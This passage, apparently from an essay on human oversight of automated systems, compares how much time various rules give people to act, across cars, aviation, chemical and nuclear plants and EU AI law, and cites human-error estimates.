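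*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests that agents ask for confirmation before high-impact actions and continue with unrelated work while they wait. This suits an agent that is about to delete records, but not one that is trying to contain a spreading failure, because waiting may do more harm than a wrong action. The paper also repeats the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer could become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures that nobody in that position could realistically have prevented.

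Requiring a stop button makes sense only if the system has a safe state to stop in. A conveyor belt does, but halting a system that is balancing an electricity grid could cause a failure, so its designers would have to build a safe fallback, much as the UN rule requires for cars.

### The rules on one scale of time

| Situation | Time | Who acts | If the person does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car about to crash | Too short for the driver | The car | Not applicable |
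| Collision advice between airliners | 5 seconds to begin | Pilots | Nothing, unless the autopilot can follow the advice |
| Self-driving car asks for a takeover | At least 10 seconds | Driver | The car stops |
| Alarm in a chemical plant | About 10 minutes or more | Operator | Other layers of protection, where the risk requires them |
| Nuclear fault in the design | First 30 minutes | Automatic systems | Not applicable |
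| The same fault later | After 30 minutes | Operators may be part of the plan | Depends on the plant |
| Risky air traffic decisions (1998 panel) | No fixed time | Controller, with computer advice | Collision-avoidance advice to the pilots |
| High-risk AI in the EU | No fixed time | Not specified | Not specified |

The times differ so much partly because a nuclear crew may have to work out which of many faults has occurred, while a pilot who hears "climb" only has to follow that instruction.

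A widely used nuclear handbook by Swain and Guttmann (1983) estimates that a control room crew has about a 10% chance of failing to diagnose an abnormal event within 10 minutes, 1% within 20 and 0.1% within 30. The 10-minute figure matches the usual credit in chemical plants, and the 30-minute figure matches what the NRC assumed for slower actions. But these estimates come mostly from expert judgment, so the agreement is not independent evidence for any of the rules.

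The curve also looks optimistic compared with results from a simulated formaldehyde plant, where people usually failed the hardest task even though they had 18 minutes. Most of the participants were students. Licensed crews would probably do better, but they can fail too, as the crew at Three Mile Island did.

In the European radar recordings, most crews did not correctly follow collision advice to climb or descend, even when the researchers gave them longer than the five seconds pilots have to respond. By ONR's reasoning about the crane driver, though, five seconds would seem reasonable, because the pilots get a clear instruction and need to make only one simple manoeuvre.
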